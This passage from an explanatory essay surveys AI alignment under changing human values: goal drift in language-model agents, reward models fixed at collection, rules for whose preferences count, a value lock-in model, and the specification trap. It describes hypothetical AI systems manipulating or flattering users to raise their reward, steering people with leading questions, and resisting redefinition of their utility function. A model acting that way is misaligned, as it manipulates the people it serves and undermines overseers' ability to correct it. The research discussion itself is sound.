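Both selves lose by undoing each other's work, and both would gain if the robot adopted one lasting utility function, Pettigrew's weighted average with equal weights for the library and the gym. The agreement has to bind both selves. Otherwise, the self in charge could forgo a conversion one week and the other could still convert the whole hall the next.

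The last row of the table is a problem for the compromise. If the library self can make its goal permanent during its first week, it gets 20 instead of 10, so it has no reason to negotiate. Both selves want stability, but which goal becomes stable may depend on which self first gets the chance to make its goal permanent. Fernando would do something similar if he signed the binding agreement to give part of his pension to charity before he came to prefer his children.

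The reply also assumes that each self cares about the weeks when it is not in charge. If the library self cared only about its own weeks, it would get 10 − 3 = 7 by converting the hall and only 5 from the compromise, so it would rather keep alternating. Many human preferences likewise concern only the time when the person holds them. Pettigrew's preference for sorbet on Monday gives him no reason to stop himself from enjoying chocolate on Friday. By contrast, someone who holds liberal views on immigration but expects to lose them cares now about the policy in 20 years, and so has a reason to resist the change or its effects.

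People's goals may also change because they don't see the change coming or can't prevent it. Neither Gandhi's pill nor an antidote to it exists. A system that could predict its own changes and edit its own code would have more opportunity than people do to settle on a stable goal, so changes in human goals are only weak evidence about what such a system would do.

### Goal drift in language models

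Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems stick to goals. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave language models a goal in their instructions, then had them act over a long period while exposed to competing goals. In some tests, the model first had to pursue a different goal to achieve the one it was given. The records of these tasks ran to more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

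All the models drifted more from their goal when the task required them to adapt over a long time and when they were pressured to abandon it, but some kept to it much better than others. Arike and colleagues found evidence that models became more likely to continue patterns in their earlier behaviour as the record of that behaviour grew longer. A model that had long pursued an instrumental goal might therefore carry on with it out of something like habit.

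*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that more recent models were better at keeping to their goal, which was to maximise a hedge fund's profits in a stock-trading simulation. They mostly kept to it under pressure. But when researchers gave them the record of a weaker model that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. How well a model followed the order of priority among its instructions was a poor predictor of whether it would resist drift.

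These models did not behave like agents guarding a utility function, since such an agent would not give up its goal because another agent had done so. However, the researchers assigned the goals in written instructions, and a model might treat such a goal as a temporary job while keeping more lasting preferences from its training. The tests measured whether the model kept doing the job. They did not let it choose whether to change those preferences, which is the choice Gandhi faces.

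Some of the drift might not be a change of goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* reports that ambiguous instructions sometimes contributed to it. A model that is unsure what its user wants could reasonably treat earlier trades as evidence of the user's wishes, much as a new employee might infer a firm's real priorities from what a predecessor did. This explanation is much less plausible if the model still copies the earlier trades when its instructions are clear.

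## What an AI system should aim at when human values change

An AI system that pursued its goal perfectly would still serve people badly if they had changed their minds since setting it. Most training methods create this risk because they use a static reward function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers. Developers use these comparisons to fit a "reward model" that predicts which answers people will prefer, then train the chatbot to score highly on it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that the preference data stay fixed after collection, while the users and the world keep changing.

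*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in. It says that current methods treat those preferences as unchanging and the same for everyone, and that this is a widely recognised problem.

The harm a fixed target does depends on what the developers fixed. The woman who gave up fish after hearing of the experiment might have an assistant that orders her food. If it learned from her old orders that a fish dinner is worth 1 to her and going without is worth 0, it will keep ordering fish. If it learned the utilities behind those orders, and also follows the research on fish, it will stop when she does. But neither assistant could serve the woman who, without learning anything new, came to subtract 15 for suffering instead of 5, because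 even the second assistant would still subtract 5.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people who compare an AI system's answers are usually judging how well an answer follows the instructions, or whether it is harmful, rather than reporting their own wishes. A standard such as "follow the user's instructions" can stay the same even if the instructions change every day. It is harder to apply when a system serves the same person for months and her instructions conflict.

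### Whose values count, and when

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's preferences an AI assistant should serve when those preferences change. In their example, Alice has health problems, so she tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food.

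They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each such move. The agent tries to get the largest total reward on average. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers anything that affects how she would score the system's behaviour, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world:

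P(next state and next θ, given the present state, the present θ and the action)

A designer could treat θ as another feature of the world and write a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues argue that this does not solve the problem, because the designer would still have to decide which θ to use when scoring each step.

In their main example, a recommender system can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it stops, he goes back to normal. These are his scores for one day:

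| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each Bob also has a view about days on which he would be the other one. Ordinary Bob would not want to see the theories even if he came to believe them. Over ten days, starting with ordinary Bob, the choice of whose scores to use decides what the system does:

| Whose scores count | Leave him alone every day | Show the theories every day | Recommended act |
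|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is on each day | 100 | −100 + 900 = 800 | Show them |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 | Show them |
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 | Leave him alone |
| Bob as he would have been without the system | 100 | −1,000 | Leave him alone |

If the system scores each day by Bob's values on that day, his objection counts only once, while his approval counts every day afterwards. The system therefore gets a higher total by converting him if it plans at least three days ahead. Over two days it would get −100 + 100 = 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. The rule may still sound fair, since Bob is the one living through each day. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems which maximise total clicks come closest to this rule.

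Using the scores at the end is worse, because a single day is enough to make conversion worthwhile. Training on human feedback resembles this rule, since people judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore gain by persuading or flattering the person who judges it.

Using the scores from the start protects ordinary Bob. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learned his preferences, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and would convert him again if he ever recovered. Retraining it later might not help, since by then he would ask for more of them. The rule can also lead a system to change what someone wants and then ignore the change. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system serving his first ambition would push him into poetry and keep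 him there.

They compare eight rules in all. The other four are:

- Score everything by one self, whom the designers pick as the right one.
- Look only one step ahead.
- Use Bob's scores on each day, but forbid any influence on how his values develop.
- Consider only policies that every possible Bob likes at least as much as inaction, and pick one that no other such policy improves on.

All four approaches leave ordinary Bob alone unless the designers choose the conspiracy theorist's values. But forbidding influence on users' values, or requiring every possible self to agree, often leaves a system with nothing it can do, which would be a poor result for a tutor or a therapy chatbot. A system that looks only one step ahead can still choose clickbait, because it counts the immediate click but not the user's later loss of trust. A system that plans further ahead will account for that loss,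 but it may also find that it gains by converting Bob.

Carroll and colleagues then describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. A fitness app can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. When she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but after exercising she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the app to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, and no rule based only on the scores can do both. The numbers are also uncertain, because the 800 in the table adds up the scores of two different Bobs and so requires the same kind of common scale as Pettigrew's weighted average. If ordinary Bob exaggerated and reported −1,000 instead of −100, the total would be −100 and the system would leave him alone.

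The designers therefore need to judge what sort of influence they are dealing with. Carroll and colleagues prove that once the designers have chosen a rule, they can express it as a static reward function, provided that each state includes a record of everything that has happened so far. The diner who was unsure whether suffering counts also had a constant utility function, defined over combinations of facts and values. A fixed function can accommodate any amount of change in Bob, but only after someone has decided which version of his values it should follow.

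Later work extends this analysis to the long-term development of a person's preferences and to whole populations. According to Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats alignment as the problem of managing how one user's preferences develop so that they stay coherent. Tomašev and colleagues ask what happens when everyone has an assistant.

### A model of value lock-in

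Value lock-in means that old values persist because something keeps people from revising them. In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, each person's values are a point in a space with 60 dimensions, of which 40 concern society as a whole and 20 concern the person's own community. Another point, the "environment", marks the values that would serve that person best under current conditions. It drifts slowly and sometimes jumps. At each step:

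1. The assistant's picture of its user moves some fraction of the way towards her present values. This fraction, λ, is its learning rate.
2. The user's values move a little at random, and a little towards the average of her neighbours' values.
3. Her values move a fraction w of the way towards the environment, as she learns from experience.
4. Her values move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's picture of her.

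Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though they accept that the term is unusual and that it could also be called influence. The assistant's picture is an average of the user's past values, so it always pulls her back towards what she used to think. If the environment moves at a steady speed, a user without neighbours ends up a fixed distance behind it:

distance behind = speed × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

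With w at 0.05, their usual setting, the model's equations give these results:

| Assistant's pull (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | Steps the user is behind a steady drift | Steps to make up half of a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 | 16 |

In the second row, the user has the values that would have suited her 40 steps ago. A stronger pull leaves her further behind, but an assistant that learns quickly does little harm. In simulations with 1,000 users, recovery from sudden jumps was much slower when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

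The user may not notice that a strong pull has left both her and the assistant further behind. How far the assistant's picture of her lags behind her depends on λ but not on α, so an assistant with a strong pull seems to fit her as well as one with a weak pull. In the model, people use an assistant more when it fits them, so she keeps using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". Flattery makes it worse by hiding whatever gap remains.

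Lock-in can also slow changes in the environment, because institutions respond to what people think. Suppose institutions move towards the average person's values as quickly as people learn from the environment. Society then changes at half the speed at which outside conditions push it if assistants exert no pull, and at a third of that speed if α equals λ.

Developers can cause a different problem by giving every assistant the same fixed principles. Suppose two communities never meet, values at +1 serve one best, values at −1 serve the other best, and the developer's principles are at 0. If α is 0.1, w is 0.05 and the assistants give equal weight to the principles and to their users, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5, halfway between the values that suit them and the developer's.

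Tomašev and colleagues propose reducing α and raising λ whenever a user's values fall far behind the environment. But to do this, the system would have to know which values suit current conditions, and it would then have little need to ask its users. Tomašev and colleagues accept that designers would have to rely on indirect signals. Very fast learning might also make the system's behaviour unstable.

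"Lock-in" overstates most of these results. Tomašev and colleagues prove that in the basic model the effects of any single jump eventually wear off, so they found slow recovery, or a lasting delay when conditions keep changing. The conclusion that influence is harmful also follows almost directly from the assumptions that assistants always pull people towards the past and that the environment always indicates which values are better. Under these assumptions, a society sliding into persecution would appear to be adapting well. Tomašev and colleagues admit that the model does not distinguish harmful shifts from good ones, and that attachment to old values might protect people if, for example, respect for human rights were declining.

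The model has no births or deaths either, so it leaves out generational replacement. It also gives every user an assistant and the same settings.

There is better evidence that AI systems influence people than that they draw people back to their earlier views. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. In another, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. Both show that AI can move people away from their earlier views, whereas the model under discussion requires AI assistants to draw them back.

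### What people would want if they knew more

Alice's assistant could aim for what she would want if she understood the consequences of both swearing off fast food and ordering it, rather than defer to either decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution. It works when a person's preferences change because she learns something. An assistant with this aim would stop ordering fish for the woman in the example as soon as it read about the experiment, perhaps before she had heard of it.

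A more ambitious version includes reflection as well as facts. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can ever be in that condition, so nobody can report what they would want. A system would have to infer this from the behaviour of ordinary, mistaken people.

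To do that, the system must separate what people want from the errors they make in pursuing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a system cannot do this from behaviour alone, even if it favours simple explanations. A man who always loses at chess might be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding. People rule out the second explanation because they already assume that chess players usually try to win, and a system would need similar assumptions about people.

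Even perfect information would not account for every change in people's values. Values also change through drift, deliberate choice and transformative experiences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that in those cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. If Aneri knew everything about police work and her own future, the training would still change what she valued.

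### Uncertainty about a fixed target

In an "assistance game", which the computer scientist Stuart Russell has championed, the system tries to maximise a person's utility function without knowing what it is. It treats what she does and says as evidence about that function, so if she corrects it, it learns that it was probably wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this uncertainty about her values might prevent some of the dangerous incentives of systems with a fixed goal.

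This supports the argument, made in reply to critics of fixed targets, that a system can revise its behaviour indefinitely while its target stays the same. The argument depends on which possibilities the system considers. Suppose an assistant starts out thinking it equally likely that a woman likes fish and orders it nine times in ten, or that she avoids it and orders it one time in ten. She orders fish 100 times in a row and then gives it up. If the assistant assumes that her values never change, each refusal cancels one earlier order, so she would have to refuse fish 100 times before the assistant again thought the two possibilities equally likely.

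Now suppose the assistant allows a 1% chance before each meal that she has changed for good. One refusal makes it only 9% confident that she has, which seems sensible given how often Keswani and colleagues found people reversing the same moral choice. Three refusals in a row make it 90% confident. The assistant still learns by conditioning on a fixed set of hypotheses, but the hypotheses now describe how her values develop over time. So uncertainty allows revision if designers include the possibility of change in those hypotheses.

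However, the assistant has learned only that her values changed, not whether it should serve the old ones or the new ones. Serving whatever a person values at the time is the rule that led to Bob becoming a conspiracy theorist.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes the more basic objection that an assistance game allows for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. If so, there may be no correct function to find. This is close to Pettigrew's reason for rejecting the One True Utility Solution, and it applies equally here. But a designer who agreed with Berlin could still include hypotheses under which a person has no preference between two options, and have the system leave those choices to her.

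### Standards that stay open to revision

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would abandon preferences as the target. They think a system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, which for a general assistant means behaving as a good assistant would. A good assistant does not claim to be certain what a user values. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without deciding which is best. It lets the user's values grow through exploration, reflection, choice and even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people, so it might refuse to help the user harm someone.

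Developers could train systems this way by asking people to judge whether behaviour is good assistance, and many already do something similar. For Alice, the standard might mean reminding her of her earlier request and then ordering the food. The proposal is more practical than trying to calculate her true utility function, but it relies on a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable influence that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not draw in detail and leave to society to negotiate. That seems reasonable, since Bob's and Diana's numbers don't measure this distinction, although a society could later regret the standard it negotiated.

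Spizzirri's "specification trap" combines three problems: facts alone do not determine values (Hume's gap), values conflict in ways that no single scale can resolve, and any description of values tends to stop fitting the world as AI changes it. The third resembles an ontological crisis. For example, developers might train an assistant to get users' consent, meaning their explicit approval. Years later, users might approve things because they have grown attached to the assistant. Their explicit approval might then no longer reflect a free choice, and neither the original instruction nor more approvals would settle whether approval or free choice was what mattered.

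According to Spizzirri, a specification becomes a trap only when it closes, meaning that it stops responding to the practice it is supposed to govern. Retraining a system every month replaces one closed specification with a newer one. Adjusting its parameters continuously does not help if the objective stays fixed. An open system could revise both its objective and the concepts it uses to interpret that objective, through continuing contact with people and with the consequences of its actions. Spizzirri compares this to children's moral development, which adults can observe and correct as it happens. A closed specification is often good enough for bounded tools under human supervision.

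Nobody has yet built an open system of this kind. Spizzirri concedes that its values might diverge from human ones, that someone might manipulate its development, and that checking it would be at least as hard as checking a closed system. The claim that these risks are easier to manage is doubtful. Adults can correct children partly because children are weaker than they are and grow up slowly, and neither is necessarily true of an AI system.

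The argument also has an internal difficulty. An open system needs some method for revising its values. If that method is fixed, the system is closed at that level by Spizzirri's own standard. Spizzirri makes the same objection to philosophers who would encode a procedure for constructing moral truths instead of the truths themselves. If the method can change too, it is hard to say what distinguishes improvement from drift. Spizzirri answers that the changes should respond to moral reasons, and *The Specification Trap* proposes tests for this. One test is whether the system's commitments stay coherent in new situations, but a system with terrible commitments might also pass it.

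Some developers have moved slightly towards openness by relying less on rules. The AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Tomašev and colleagues quote its contrast between clear rules, which are predictable but "fail to anticipate every situation", and judgement, which can adapt to new ones. They think a constitution that favours judgement should, in principle, cope better with changing circumstances. Spizzirri, writing about constitutional methods in general, is less hopeful, arguing that principles such as "be helpful" and "be harmless" describe a conflict without resolving it, and that the trained model resolves it by weights nobody can inspect.

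### Steering what the system learns

A system that never updates can hold people to their old values. But if a system does update, and what it learns will determine how it scores outcomes later, it may have a reason to influence what it learns, as Armstrong described in 2015.

Suppose an assistant has to find out whether its owner wants fish or vegetables for the coming year, and thinks each is equally likely. It scores 10 for serving good fish if she wants fish, but only 4 for serving vegetables if she wants vegetables, because the local vegetables are poor. Serving the wrong food scores 0. A neutral question would reveal what she wants, while a leading question would get the answer "fish" either way.

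| What the score depends on | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| The answer she gives | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 | 10 |
| What she wanted before the question | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |

Under the first rule, the assistant should ask the leading question. Under the second, it gains nothing by steering her, because it can learn what she wanted yesterday but can't change it. Its expectations about her earlier wishes then obey the reflection principle, so no question can shift them, on average, in a direction it prefers.

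The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed periodically redefining a system's utility function to keep up with human values. This would avoid locking in a single function, but Everitt and colleagues showed that a system that foresaw the next redefinition would have a reason to resist it. If it couldn't prevent the change, it could still try to influence the people whose values would determine the next function. Hibbard also suggested judging outcomes at one time by the values of people at another, so that the system would gain nothing by altering those people, much as with the second rule in the table. Between redefinitions, though, the system would still serve people's old values, as the system that made Derek a poet did.

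The second rule also works only when the owner already has an answer for the assistant to find. If she has never thought about what she wants to eat, and would say "fish" or "vegetables" depending on how the assistant put the question, then even a careful question helps to create the preference. In that case the assistant cannot simply avoid influencing her, so it has to do so in an acceptable way.

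Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a way to remove the motive for steering, developed for systems that take on different tasks. The system would rank outcomes only within a given sequence of instructions and have no preference between sequences. It would do a good job of serving fish to an owner who asked for fish, or vegetables to one who asked for vegetables, and would have no reason to change what either asks for. The researchers say it is unclear how to engineer this at scale. The idea would also have a drawback if designers extended it from instructions to values. A system with no preference about which values people come to hold would not try to convert Bob to conspiracy theories, but it would have no reason to help him if someone else did.
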